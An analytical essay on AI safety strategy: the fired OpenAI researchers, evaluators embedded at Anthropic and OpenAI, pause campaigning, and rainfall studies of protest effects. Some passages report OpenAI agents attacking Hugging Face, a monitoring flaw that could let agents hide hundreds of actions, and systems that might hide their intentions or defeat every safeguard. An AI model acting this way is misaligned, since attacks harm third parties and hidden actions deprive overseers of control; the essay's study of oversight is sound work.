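Outsiders can't tell who is right. The researchers' own account includes one incident that OpenAI might reasonably have cared about. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they said Wang had accidentally opened a sensitive email but had reported it to an executive. They also said they had coordinated with board members and senior executives on their contact with outside groups.

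The effect of the dismissals on colleagues doesn't depend on who is right. Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outside evaluators. If that's true, the dismissals made staff less likely to tell someone when they see danger, which is one of the main ways insiders are supposed to help. The three dismissed employees asked OpenAI not to use the dismissals as an excuse to drop its outside evaluators. Wang wrote that the company's leaders claimed to agree strongly with the letter. OpenAI replied that it was finalising contracts with evaluators.

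### Evaluators inside the building

Those contracts began with "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay Amodei published on 12 September. He proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators a permanent place inside, that the industry coordinate its pace and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed only to the first, which a company can do alone without slowing down. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei wrote the essay after researchers had left Anthropic and spoken publicly about the threat to humanity, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a reprinted CNBC report. Their departures may have pushed him to act, but so may the Hugging Face attack two months earlier.

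Anthropic followed through on 15 October, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The team of six got company computers, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic may remove information only in a few predefined categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. METR does not have access to some information, including customer data and details of how Anthropic designs its models.

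METR is the only evaluator with this much freedom. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three levels of access. At the lowest, groups such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio need Anthropic's approval before they publish. Anthropic compares the top level to the examiners that regulators place inside the largest banks. This comparison makes the arrangement look stronger than it is, because Anthropic chose to invite METR, whereas a bank can't remove its examiners.

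OpenAI's version is narrower. On 16 November it signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will place six people in the company for four months to check whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says the terms don't meet Altman's promise of employee-like access. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September, and didn't mention Altman's earlier, stronger promise. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers monitor and correct training, which Mowshowitz thinks looks much like contract work.

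Even so, insiders and their allies gained a lot here. Before the attack, evaluators mostly tested models from outside and depended on whatever a company chose to show them. By November, METR had staff inside Anthropic and an agreement to examine a live training run at OpenAI. Both companies kept control over what to train and release. No one has settled who should pay for this work in the long run, which matters because an evaluator funded by a company has a reason to keep it happy.

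### When safety costs a company its position

Companies have generally accepted changes that didn't put them behind a competitor and refused those that required larger sacrifices. They published frameworks, dropped exit agreements, endorsed a letter and let evaluators in. But OpenAI did not give up a fifth of its computing power, and Anthropic did not give up its freedom to keep training.

OpenAI's pauses don't fit this pattern neatly, because the company paused even though it stood to lose a lot by doing so. The attack seems to have made the difference, because OpenAI then stood to lose a lot by continuing as well. In a normal month, a safety researcher who asks for a two-week pause is asking the company to fall two weeks behind its rivals. After the attack, the same pause could prevent another break-in. Insiders may therefore achieve the most if they have a plan ready for when something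 goes wrong.

That is useful, but it does little to reassure people who fear extinction. They worry about a system that could hide its intentions until people can no longer stop it, and such a system might not give a warning. The pauses were also short, and OpenAI itself ended each one after tightening its defences. Training resumed on 1 October. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research reported that they had found a flaw in a pilot review earlier in the year that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified this.

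No company has stopped for long while its rivals kept going. Because of this, Amodei and the July letter both conclude that governments have to make it possible for everyone to slow down together. That is an odd position for the strategy of working inside AI companies, because some of the industry's most influential insiders are saying they can't do the most important thing from there.

### Successes that nobody sees

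All of these cases became public, which biases the record against insiders. A manager who cancels a risky experiment after an engineer objects has no reason to announce it, and the engineer usually isn't free to. Defeats become public more easily because people who lose an important argument sometimes resign and explain why. Korbak's warnings about monitoring are public because OpenAI dismissed him. Had he won the argument quietly, he would probably still work there, and few outsiders would have heard of his warnings.

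Even the successes people report are often vague. 80,000 Hours says that OpenAI employees raised concerns publicly and privately about the company's political activities, and that this led to "meaningful clarifications and commitments". It doesn't say what OpenAI committed to or whether the concerns raised privately made any difference.

Insiders have probably achieved more than the public record suggests, but there are limits to how much more. Companies like to advertise their safety work, so a success that makes them look good seldom stays secret. Some defeats stay hidden too, when the person who lost keeps the job and says nothing. The biggest successes would be hard to hide. An AI company could drop one dangerous experiment without anyone noticing, but if it stopped building more capable models for a year, its customers and investors would want to know why. The hidden successes are therefore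 likely to be mostly ones that were small or required little sacrifice from the company, although a great many small ones could still matter.

Evaluators inside the companies could make more of this visible. METR has the right to publish on Anthropic's safety practices, and might eventually show outsiders how often the company listens to its safety staff. Apollo has less freedom at OpenAI, because it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. To judge the strategy of working inside AI companies, outsiders would need to know things like who objected to a training run and whether anyone listened, and only employees could tell them most of this.

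## How could public pressure lower the risk?

Slowing all the AI companies down together may require governments to act, and people who play the outside game doubt that expert advice will be enough to make them do so. Their theory of change (the steps by which an activity is supposed to achieve its goal) is that a message gets people's attention and changes their opinions, and the issue then comes to matter enough to them that they write to their representatives or vote on it. The resulting pressure on politicians and companies would lead to a binding rule that lowers the risk of extinction.

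The chain has six steps, so if each had an even chance of working, all six would work less than 2% of the time. That estimate is probably too low, because the steps aren't independent. A frightening accident could get attention, change minds and alarm ministers in the same week. But a campaign can succeed at several steps and still not reduce the risk.

### Where the chain can break

Public attention fades quickly. Social Change Lab recalls in *Where is the AI safety movement?* (Waging Nonviolence, 2025) that after Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said he was worried about the end of humanity, news coverage soon turned to other subjects. Campaigners may also reach mostly people who already agree with them. CeSIA found that the vast majority of likes on its LinkedIn posts came from its own community.

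Public opinion looks like less of an obstacle. Polls in 2023 found that 51% to 61% of American adults favoured a pause. Trazzi, the hunger striker, told Transformer that people mostly don't need convincing. They just need to be told they can make their representatives listen. But it's easy to agree with a pollster, and in 2025 Social Change Lab thought most people were more infatuated with AI than afraid of it.

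PauseAI thinks politicians usually fail to act on AI risk because voters don't treat it as a priority. In 2026, it illustrated this with a hypothetical member of the European Parliament who hears an excellent briefing on the danger and more or less believes it. She does nothing, because acting would mean a fight with a growing industry and her constituents never write to her about AI. PauseAI says this matches its experience. At its Brussels conference that February, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the Parliament, agreed with the group but asked for more public support.

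PauseAI wants to organise people worried about AI into a group that politicians can see and count. It draws on Charles Tilly, a scholar of social movements, who thought political leaders take notice when a movement's members seem worthy, united, numerous and committed. On this view, it doesn't matter much if supporters write clumsy letters to politicians, since experts supply the arguments and the letters only have to show that voters care. This is plausible, but PauseAI also offers supporters a tool for sending an email in under a minute, which may not show politicians much commitment.

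Even visible support may not put pressure on anyone. The writer Anton Leicht points out in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025) that politicians don't care much about a few thousand activists' votes. They treat a movement as a sign of what many other voters think, but may stop if they learn that funders built it. They might then also dismiss people who were worried all along. Leicht notes that 99 US senators voted down a proposed ban on state AI laws in 2025 after becoming convinced that the opposition was genuine.

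Industry can also outspend campaigners. Transformer reports that Leading the Future, a network of political funds whose backers include OpenAI's Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. PauseAI says it ran on less than $600,000 in its first three years.

The pressure then has to produce a law that reduces the risk. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety advocacy* warns that opponents sometimes get a dozen chances to kill a bill. A government can also respond to public worry with a popular rule that barely affects extinction risk. Leicht adds that some apparent victories could make things worse, for example if companies stopped releasing their most advanced models but kept using them internally.

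A good law may also come too late. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that political institutions move very slowly while AI advances quickly. He writes that in only four years, AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

### Shortcuts through the chain

Organising the public takes longer than convincing one powerful person, but the influence lasts longer, and an organised public can hold a sympathetic politician to a promise when lobbyists push back. Convincing one powerful person can still replace years of work on public opinion if that person can act alone. CeSIA relies on this when it approaches ministerial advisers in France, though its co-founder admits that such access can disappear on election day.

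Events can also convince powerful people. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman called the Hugging Face attack the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally". He later said companies might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt. Campaigners can quote him to ministers who think a slowdown is a fringe idea.

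Some officials already have the powers that campaigners want them to use. When OpenAI tried to change from a non-profit to a for-profit, campaign groups briefed the attorneys general of California and Delaware and organised a coalition letter. The attorneys general eventually imposed several legal controls on the company without needing a new law.

Campaigners can also pressure a company directly, through its customers, investors or staff. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on military targeting, and Google stopped the work. But 80,000 Hours adds that Google has since agreed to let the US government use its AI for "all lawful purposes". A company can reverse a voluntary concession, so campaigners usually want a binding rule in the end.

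### What campaigns could change without winning a law

Elmore, whose 2023 case for public campaigning is one of the fullest, hopes that campaigning will widen the Overton window as well as persuade governments to adopt the rule she asks for. If demanding a worldwide halt became respectable, a strict licensing scheme would no longer look extreme, and this would help insiders negotiate for more modest measures. Leicht thinks this works only if officials can tell the moderates from the radicals, and he doubts they can, partly because both groups may have the same funders.

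CeSIA's co-founder thinks recent events have done more than any open letter to widen the range of AI policies that are politically acceptable. His example is Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability alarmed officials. But he says those officials didn't become equally worried about losing control of AI, so somebody still has to explain that danger.

Elmore's next aim is to shift the burden of proof. Companies can currently build a model unless someone shows that it's too dangerous, and she wants them to have to show that it's safe. The change would matter most when the evidence is unclear, as it was with Anthropic's tests of biological knowledge. A company can now continue after an unclear result, but Elmore's rule would require it to stop.

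Elmore points out that even a duty to describe possible harms can slow a project. American law requires agencies to assess the environmental effects of certain construction projects in advance, and by one estimate the average assessment takes 3.4 years. A strict demand for proof of safety would go further and amount to a ban for now, because nobody can yet reliably check what goals a model has acquired. Elmore would welcome that, but companies would probably fight such a rule as hard as an open ban.

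Public campaigns can also use people who have no technical skills. Elmore argues that campaigning doesn't compete with research for staff, because it needs different abilities. Adding researchers might not help much on its own. Michael Dickens, who reviewed the field for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, found that research reduces risk only when governments and AI companies adopt its recommendations, and that too few people work on persuading them.

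PauseAI says about 200 people apply to volunteer each month, more than it can train, so it wants experienced organisers to teach new ones. It expects people to join mostly through friends. Its evidence includes the sociologist Doug McAdam's study of Freedom Summer, a dangerous 1964 civil rights campaign in Mississippi. All the applicants believed in the cause, but those who took part had closer ties to other participants and more organising experience than those who withdrew.

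New members bring their own concerns, however. Leicht expects a large movement to shift its focus to jobs, the environment or general dislike of technology companies, which are easier to campaign on than extinction. PauseAI makes its chapters sign a charter and can take away their right to use its name. That may keep a chapter's official message consistent, but it can't stop members from caring more about their jobs than about extinction.

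Some campaigners think a movement gets its strength from everyday concerns. Amba Kak of AI Now, a research institute that studies the power of technology companies, says policy work won't succeed unless people build power from below, which requires showing them how AI affects their material lives. Her argument is about holding AI companies to account in general, and a movement could succeed at that while doing little about superintelligence.

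Finally, an organisation can prepare for an incident. Social Change Lab says shocking events amplify existing movements more than they create new ones. The Chernobyl disaster, for example, mobilised the anti-nuclear movement. In Social Change Lab's report *AI is on the march. Is the AI safety movement ready?*, Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel (2025) argue that such movements may be well suited to AI because its development is fast and unpredictable. They think movements could press companies and politicians to be as cautious as the public wants.

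PauseAI has built a system for alerting volunteers quickly, which it first used when Anthropic released Mythos. But a crowd that gathers after an accident also needs a specific demand. PauseAI says a pause would require a finished technical plan and agreement among experts and leaders, and it mostly leaves both to other groups.

### Why ask for a pause?

An organised public could demand almost any safety rule. Elmore chose a worldwide pause on the most capable models until it's safe to continue, partly because "Pause AI" is short and hard to distort. "Align AI" needs a long explanation, and "regulate AI" could mean almost anything, including rules that suit the companies. A pause would also stop many other harms from getting worse, such as job losses and misinformation, so people with different worries can support it.

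Elmore thinks campaigners need to show what the public wants a law to achieve, and can leave the details to legislators and policy experts. PauseAI adds that a movement can't rally behind a carefully hedged list of policies. It describes the pause as a means of preventing catastrophe, and says it would back a better one if one appeared.

People who support the same slogan can still disagree about which models to stop and when to start again. In its 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause, while Elmore wants one that could last for decades if safety research goes badly.

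Some people would rather pause only when AI is on the verge of superintelligence, so that researchers could study the most relevant systems during the pause. Elmore replies that nobody knows where that point is, that stopping there would leave no margin for error, and that nobody can predict how long it would take to win a pause. These are good reasons to start campaigning early, even for people who want the pause to come later.

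### Would smaller demands achieve more?

CeSIA's co-founder worries that groups seeking a worldwide halt neglect less demanding measures that could pass, such as making companies report dangerous incidents. California's experience partly supports him. In February 2024, state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests before release and made companies liable for certain harms. The governor vetoed it seven months later. Wiener then introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, and dropped a requirement for outside audits to improve its chances of passing. It became law in September 2025 and requires the largest AI companies to publish their safety protocols, report catastrophic incidents and protect whistleblowers.

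But 80,000 Hours says much of the coalition and policy groundwork from the defeated first bill carried over to the second and helped it pass quickly. An ambitious demand can therefore help a modest one, at least when the same people are willing to compromise afterwards. However, SB 1047 was far less ambitious than a pause, so we can learn little from its history about how officials would treat a demand for one.

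Leicht thinks that small measures, such as transparency rules, are too dull to inspire a movement, but that ambitious demands go out of date. If a movement had formed around halting AI at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, its demand would now be unworkable, and many members would see any change to it as a betrayal. He prefers groups with narrow concerns, such as artists worried about copyright.

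PauseAI's demand isn't tied to a particular model, which avoids part of Leicht's objection. The group also argues that voters who care about catastrophe would help any serious safety law, even if a pause never came. Leicht replies that politicians can more easily pass something ineffective and claim they listened when a law is only loosely connected to what the movement wants. PauseAI could reduce that danger by telling its members which bills matter, and it says it would hire a policy director to do this kind of work if it had more money.

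Much of this dispute depends on whether several small safeguards together greatly reduce the risk. Suppose an AI company has three safeguards that each miss 10% of dangerous behaviour. If they fail independently, only 0.1% gets past all three, but if the same behaviour defeats every safeguard, 10% still does. CeSIA's co-founder thinks insiders tend to expect something closer to the first case, while outsiders expect a superintelligent system to use the same abilities to get past every safeguard. If the outsiders are right, incident reporting and audits could still provide evidence of danger, but they wouldn't be a substitute for a halt.

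### Who gets ahead during a pause?

A pause that binds only some companies or countries could let the others take the lead. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and that the United States and its allies should not squander their advantage over China. According to Fudan University's summary of its position, Anthropic has proposed that leading AI companies coordinate a slowdown, but says a pause by only one company would accomplish much less.

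PauseAI replies that it wants a binding treaty, not a halt by one country. It points out that leading Chinese scientists have signed statements about catastrophic risk, and that constant talk of a race encourages China to race. This answers the objection to the policy, but campaigners can't choose which governments respond first. In mid-2026 PauseAI had groups in more than 15 countries but no organised presence in Asia. Public pressure could therefore restrain democratic governments well before it affected China's. PauseAI hopes that a government under pressure at home would bring other governments into talks, as Britain did when it hosted the 2023 AI summit.

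A partial pause might reduce the American lead less than critics expect. In *America First*, mtslive suggests that if foreign companies depend on copying or building on American models, an American slowdown would slow them too, but admits that this is speculation with little evidence. A single company's pause could also serve as a warning, and what the company gave up by pausing would make the warning more credible.

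The other main objection is that computing power accumulates during a pause. Even if slower companies ordered fewer chips, as Remmelt Ellen expects, training methods would probably keep improving, and Elmore points out that methods are harder to regulate than hardware. When the pause ended, a company could apply years of improvements in methods to far more computing power, and its next model might be superintelligent sooner than anyone expected.

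Elmore concedes that this could conceivably make a pause too dangerous. She suggests controlling chip production more tightly or raising the limit on training compute in scheduled steps, and she thinks the extra time for safety research would still be worth the risk. Scheduled steps are sensible, but they would turn the pause into a slow, managed expansion, which is much harder to sum up in a protest slogan. The danger is greatest if a pause ends suddenly, so a treaty that countries might abandon would need a plan for how AI development would restart.

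### Does the public have a right to know?

Most of these arguments treat warning the public as a way to change policy, but Elmore also thinks it's good in itself. She says it feels wrong to keep warnings from people when researchers aren't on track to solve the problem in a way that requires secrecy. PauseAI objects that AI companies are racing toward superintelligence without democratic consent, and 80,000 Hours describes advocacy as part of how the public gets a say in a democracy. If a project might kill people, they have a strong claim to know about it even if they can't stop it, much as a patient has a claim to know about an illness that doctors can't cure.

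The two views can lead to different messages. In a 2026 experiment with British adults, Social Change Lab found that reading about human extinction made people less willing to act than reading about any other harm it tested. Someone who only wants results might talk about jobs and leave extinction out. Someone who believes in a duty to inform can start with jobs, as PauseAI does in one of its campaigns, but has to mention extinction eventually. They also have to admit that some researchers put the probability of extinction close to zero, even if this makes the message less effective.

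People can fulfil a duty to inform by telling the truth in interviews and books, without joining a march, demanding a pause or organising their audience. Leicht could therefore accept the duty and still oppose building a movement. The duty also applies to employees of AI companies, who may know more about the danger than campaigners do but have less freedom to discuss it.

People who see campaigning only as a means to an end need stronger evidence that it works. When Social Change Lab applied for money to test different messages, it warned that without such research AI advocates would continue to operate "without empirical evidence on effective strategies". It had an interest in saying so, but its warning is a reason to look at the evidence from older movements.

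## Do protests change votes, opinion and policy?

Large, peaceful protests in the United States have probably won votes for the causes behind them. Evidence that protests change laws is much weaker, and almost nobody has studied marches as small as those about AI. The best research covers a tax revolt, the first Earth Day and the women's marches of 2017, so AI campaigners have to judge how much of it applies to them.

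### Why correlation misleads

Protest and public support often rise together because something else caused both. Suppose support for an AI pause rises in Britain after the London march of November 2026. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer, and the news may have brought some people to the march and changed the minds of others who stayed at home, so the march itself may not explain the rise.

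Support also causes protests. Organisers can attract large crowds more easily in towns that already agree with them, so a researcher who compared towns with large and small protests would find more votes for the cause where the protests were large, even if the protests hadn't changed any votes. Researchers can adjust for things they have measured, such as income or past election results, but not for local anger that no survey has picked up.

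Researchers can't randomly assign mass protests to towns, so they can't solve this problem with a proper experiment. The nearest substitute is a natural experiment, which uses a chance event in place of random assignment. Rain works well because it keeps people at home. If two counties are equally likely to get rain on the day of a protest and only one does, the dry county will probably have the larger protest, for reasons unrelated to its politics. If the two counties later vote differently, the size of the protest may be the reason.

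The comparison has to be between places with the same usual chance of rain. Wet regions differ from dry ones in many ways, including how they vote, and those differences could be mistaken for effects of the protests.

### The Tea Party rallies of 2009

Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013), in *Do Political Protests Matter?*, applied this method to the Tea Party, an American conservative movement against taxes and government spending. Between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended rallies in 542 counties for its first big national protest on 15 April 2009, the deadline for filing income tax returns. Because the tax deadline fixed the date, organisers couldn't wait for better weather.

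The researchers had data on 2,758 counties and counted 588 as rainy, meaning that at least a tenth of an inch fell that day. Rainy and dry counties had voted in much the same way in 2006 and 2008. But in the November 2010 elections to the House of Representatives, the Republican vote was 1.04 percentage points lower in counties where it had rained on the rallies, measured as a share of the whole population, including children and people who didn't vote. That share averaged about 15%, so Republicans lost roughly one vote in fourteen.

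To express this as an effect per protester, the researchers also had to estimate how many people the rain had kept at home. They found that it cut attendance by 0.082 percentage points of the population, which was about half the average turnout of 0.16%. Dividing the effect on votes by the effect on attendance gives the number of votes per protester:

1.04 ÷ 0.082 ≈ 12.7

The published figure is 12.59 because the researchers divided before rounding. So in a county of 100,000 people, rain kept about 82 people away from the rally and reduced the Republican vote by about 1,040 a year and a half later.

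That number has a wide margin of error, from about 4 to about 21 votes. It also depends on how many people attended, and the three sources that counted the crowds often disagreed. The researchers used the average. If they had used the highest count for each county, the estimated effect of rain on attendance would have been 0.17 points, and the same division would give about six votes per protester. Their estimate for the whole country, 3.2 to 5.8 million extra Republican votes, works out to about seven votes per protester. It's fairly safe to conclude that each protester brought in more than one vote, but the figure of twelve is uncertain.

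Democratic votes hardly changed. The rallies therefore seem to have worked mostly by getting sympathetic people to vote, although a survey shortly before the election suggests that they changed some opinions too. The share of people who strongly supported the Tea Party was about 6 points higher in districts where it hadn't rained than in districts where it had. The average share was 12%.

### How one afternoon could matter for so long

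One theory is that politicians don't know exactly what voters want, so when a protest is unexpectedly large, they infer that more people care about the issue than they had thought. PauseAI's plan for a visible movement relies partly on this idea.

Madestam and colleagues doubt that their results arose only because the protests showed politicians what voters already believed. If so, politicians in rainy districts should have learned the same thing from polls, letters and later meetings, and the gap between rainy and dry districts should have shrunk. By one measure, the voting records of House members, the gap was slightly larger in 2010 than in 2009.

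The researchers think the rallies built local organisations instead. Many Tea Party activists first met at the rallies, then formed groups that kept meeting. Dry counties had about 13% more local organisers the next year, gave more money to a Tea Party campaign fund and had much larger rallies on the following tax day. Newspaper coverage mattered less. In the week of the first rallies, local papers in dry areas each published about one more article on the Tea Party than papers in rainy areas, but the gap then mostly disappeared, returning only around a few big events.

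If this is right, a protest's main effect may be to bring new people to the next meeting. That's encouraging for small movements, since newcomers can meet each other at a march of any size. But the Tea Party's new members had an obvious task between protests, which was helping to elect Republicans.

### The 627 other days

Rain falls on whole regions at once, so the 2,758 counties aren't separate tests. One storm might happen to cover an area that was already turning away from the Republicans, and a researcher could mistake that shift for an effect of the rallies.

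To find out how often such coincidences occur, Madestam and colleagues repeated their analysis with rainfall from 627 other April days between 1980 and 2008, which they called placebo dates. Rain on an April day in 1987 can't have kept anyone away from a rally in 2009, so if it appears to affect the 2010 election, that is only because it happened to fall in places that later voted differently.

Of the placebo dates, 3.7% produced a bigger fall in the Republican vote than the real date did, and 9.1% produced a bigger change in either direction. Researchers usually want this kind of figure to be below 5%. The team had predicted a fall, and the result narrowly meets that threshold if we count only falls, but misses it if we count rises too. The evidence is stronger when the study's outcomes, from donations to election results, are combined. No placebo date produced as large a fall in the combined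 measure, and 2.9% produced a larger change in either direction.

The vote result is therefore only suggestive on its own, but it becomes persuasive when combined with the many other measures that moved as the researchers had expected.

### Is rain a fair test?

The method assumes that rain affected the election only by shrinking the rallies. The placebo dates can't test this assumption, because there were no rallies on those days for rain to affect in other ways.

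Madestam and colleagues point out two ways rain could have reduced votes other than by lowering attendance. People who attended in the rain may have had a miserable time, made fewer friends and gone home less enthusiastic. Reporters may also have skipped the rally because of the weather, whatever its size. In either case the rally would still have mattered, but dividing the lost votes by the number of missing protesters would overstate each protester's effect.

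The political scientist Jonathan Mellon makes a broader criticism in *Rain, Rain, Go Away*. Social scientists' own papers show that weather affects nearly 200 different things, and rain could influence an outcome through any of them instead of the one a researcher is studying. This is a serious problem for studies that use a whole season's rain, which can change harvests, incomes and migration. It's less serious for studies that use rain on a single day, since few of that day's other effects could influence an election 18 months later. Still, readers should want a specific reason to trust each rainfall study.

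Rain mostly deters people who are only mildly keen to protest, so even if the assumption holds, the method measures their effect and not that of the committed people who come anyway. The mildly keen may be more persuasive, because their neighbours see them as ordinary voters. A small AI march probably consists mostly of committed people.

The method also can't detect anything that affected the whole country equally. If national television coverage of the rallies won over or put off voters everywhere, rainy and dry counties would have changed by the same amount, and comparing them would show no effect.

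### Earth Day, the Women's March and Black Lives Matter

Three later studies used weather in the same way, with mixed success.

Daniel Hungerman and Vivek Moorthy (2023) studied the first Earth Day, on 22 April 1970, when Americans across the country attended demonstrations and teach-ins about pollution. Using surveys from 1977 to 1993, they compared places where it had rained that day with places where it hadn't. Support for environmental spending was about 0.9 points higher where it hadn't rained, a difference that could be due to chance. Among people who had been under 20 at the time, the difference was about 1.7 points and statistically significant.

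They also looked at birth defects, which pollution can cause. If Earth Day led to cleaner air and water, places where it didn't rain that day should have had fewer birth defects, and in the 1980s they did. Rain on the days before and after Earth Day didn't predict the outcomes, and tests using hundreds of placebo dates gave little sign of a false result. These checks are the most reassuring in any of the four studies.

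The statistical link between a sunny day in 1970 and healthier babies ten years later is strong, but it's uncertain how one led to the other. Of the five pollutants the researchers examined, only carbon monoxide clearly improved, and two got slightly worse. With five pollutants tested, one clear improvement could be due to chance.

Felipe González and Magdalena Larreboure (2021) studied whether the Women's March of January 2017, held in hundreds of American towns the day after Donald Trump's inauguration, helped female candidates in the 2018 elections. They estimated that an extra 1% of the population marching raised the vote share of women and candidates from other under-represented groups by 12.7 points. Turnout also rose, and women in both parties benefited.

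However, rain did not predict how many people marched, so the researchers had an algorithm choose the combination of weather measurements that best predicted attendance. This technique is legitimate, but it makes errors harder to spot because nobody can say in advance why that combination should keep people at home. The paper also gives its main result as 12.95 points in one place and 12.70 in another. The difference is trivial, but it suggests that the analysis changed between drafts.

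The study of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests has a bigger problem. Bouke Klein Teeselink and Georgios Melios estimated that an extra 1% of a county's population protesting raised the Democratic share of that year's presidential vote by about 3.3 points. But when they compared rain during the protests with rain in nine placebo periods, rain in six of the nine also appeared to affect the election. Chance alone should produce fewer than one such result. Rain in the fortnight from 29 April, before the police killing of George Floyd set off the protests, seemed to matter almost as much as rain during them.

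The researchers' explanation is that wet weather persists. A county with a rainy June has often had a rainy April, so April's rain may stand in for June's. That could be true, but we would expect the same result if rainy counties were moving away from the Democrats for some unrelated reason. Until someone can tell these explanations apart, the study isn't good evidence that the protests won votes.

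### Adding the studies together

Michael Dickens published a meta-analysis in 2025 that combined the results of several of these studies. He excluded studies that only found a correlation, and he left out the Black Lives Matter study because it failed placebo tests. He estimated that peaceful protests raised support for the protesters' side by an average of 1.59 percentage points.

Only two of the three studies in this average measured votes, one for Republicans and the other for female candidates. For the third, on Earth Day, Dickens substituted survey support for environmental spending. Because these outcomes are quite different, the average is useful as a sign that the effects point the same way, but campaigners can't use it to estimate how many votes to expect.

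The 1.59 points is the difference between places with good and bad weather, not between places with and without a protest. Since rain only makes a crowd smaller, the effect of holding a protest at all could be larger. In the Tea Party study, rain kept away about half the protesters. If the half who still came had as much effect as the half who stayed away would have had, the full effect would be about double.

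Publication bias, by contrast, can make protests look more effective than they are. Journals prefer striking results, and a researcher who finds that a protest had no effect may never write it up. In a separate meta-analysis of experiments in which people read about protests, published studies found an average effect of 0.39 on a standard scale, while unpublished ones found 0.22. The gap disappeared, however, once the researchers allowed for differences between the protests.

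Dickens had too few studies to measure publication bias directly, so for every real study he added an imaginary one that was equally precise and had found no effect. The average effect fell to 0.80 points and only just remained statistically significant. Adding a zero for every real result will always cut the average roughly in half, so the lower figure isn't an estimate of the true effect. The exercise does show that three unpublished studies like these would be enough to turn fairly strong evidence into weak evidence.

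Dickens donated to PauseAI US in 2024 and says he would prefer to find that protests work. He also hadn't published his methods in advance and had little experience of meta-analysis. But he excluded a study that would have raised his average slightly, and he listed the changes he made to his method. He puts the chance that protests work in some contexts at 90%, which seems reasonable for large, peaceful, national protests in the United States. He also reviewed Omar Wasow's finding that violent protests in the 1960s lost their side votes, but left it out of this average.

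### From votes to laws

James Özden and Sam Glover of Social Change Lab reviewed a wider range of research in 2022, including studies that Dickens later excluded. They rated their confidence in nine claims about what protest movements can do:

| Protest movements can... | Confidence |
|---|---|
| have significant short-term effects | Strong |
| achieve their aims in North America and western Europe | Strong |
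| shift votes by 2 to 5% | Medium |
| shift public opinion by up to 10% | Medium |
| change what the media and public discuss | Medium |
| change policy | Low |
| change what policymakers believe | Low |
| achieve their aims in the Global South | Low |
| have significant long-term effects | Low |

The ratings depended largely on how many sound studies supported each claim. One critic objected that this method could make almost anything look true if enough people had studied it. Social Change Lab answered that it had also looked for studies with contrary findings and hadn't left any out because of their results. Dickens thought the reviewers had treated some correlations as causes, but he agreed overall with the strong and medium ratings.

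The low confidence rating for policy matters most to people worried about extinction, because they need governments or companies to act differently. The reviewers gave this rating because they found little research, some of which found no effect, but it doesn't mean that protests probably fail to change policy.

Dickens didn't examine the policy claims because, he said, none of the natural experiments had tested them. But Madestam and colleagues did test them, at least in part, in their Tea Party study. They used scores from 0 to 100 that the American Conservative Union, a campaign group, gave House members based on their votes. In 2010, members from districts with rain on the day of the rallies scored 3 to 4 points lower, equivalent to about one fewer conservative vote out of the 24 that the group counted.

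One vote in 24 is a real change in behaviour, and it came from sitting politicians, not new ones whom the Tea Party had helped to elect. But it might not have changed any law, since many bills would have passed or failed anyway. The result for 2009 also disappeared when the researchers measured rainfall slightly differently. They also found that Democrats in dry districts were about 9 percentage points more likely to retire before the election. That estimate is hard to take literally, because fewer than 5% of all House Democrats retired.

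In an experiment, Ruud Wouters and Stefaan Walgrave (2017) showed Belgian politicians news reports about a demonstration and varied the details. More impressive protests made the politicians think the issue mattered more, moved them toward the protesters' position and made them more likely to say they would act. The changes were small, about 0.4 points on a ten-point scale. The number of protesters and their agreement with one another had the most influence, so a march of a few hundred people is at a disadvantage. The experiment also measured only what politicians said they intended to do, and saying you will ask a question in parliament is much easier than voting against your party.

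Some of the British policymakers Social Change Lab interviewed thought that most protest movements achieve very little, but they could name a few that had clearly changed policy on animal welfare and climate change.

### Why the 3.5 per cent rule doesn't apply

Campaigners sometimes cite a much more hopeful finding. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth studied hundreds of campaigns from 1900 to 2006 with Maria Stephan, and noticed that none had failed once 3.5% of the population actively took part. This became known as the 3.5% rule, and climate activists in particular used it as a target. The threshold would be about 2.4 million people in Britain and about 12 million in the United States.

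The campaigns in that research were trying to overthrow a government, expel an occupying army or win independence. They succeeded partly because rulers depend on obedience. Some soldiers, police officers and civil servants stop following orders when a crowd is large enough to include their relatives and neighbours, and the ruler may then lose the ability to govern.

A campaign for an AI treaty instead needs an elected government to stay in office, pass a complicated law and enforce it for years. Ministers can ignore a very large march without risking desertion by the army. At worst, they may lose the next election. An AI company depends on its engineers and investors, who can ignore a crowd outside.

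A correspondent quoted in *When do protests affect policy?* (2017), a post on a statistics blog, similarly said that protests clearly changed events in dictatorships, such as those of Eastern Europe in 1989, but that clear examples are harder to find in democracies. One reason may be that people in democracies have other ways to get what they want, so by the time a protest is huge, parties are often already competing for its supporters.

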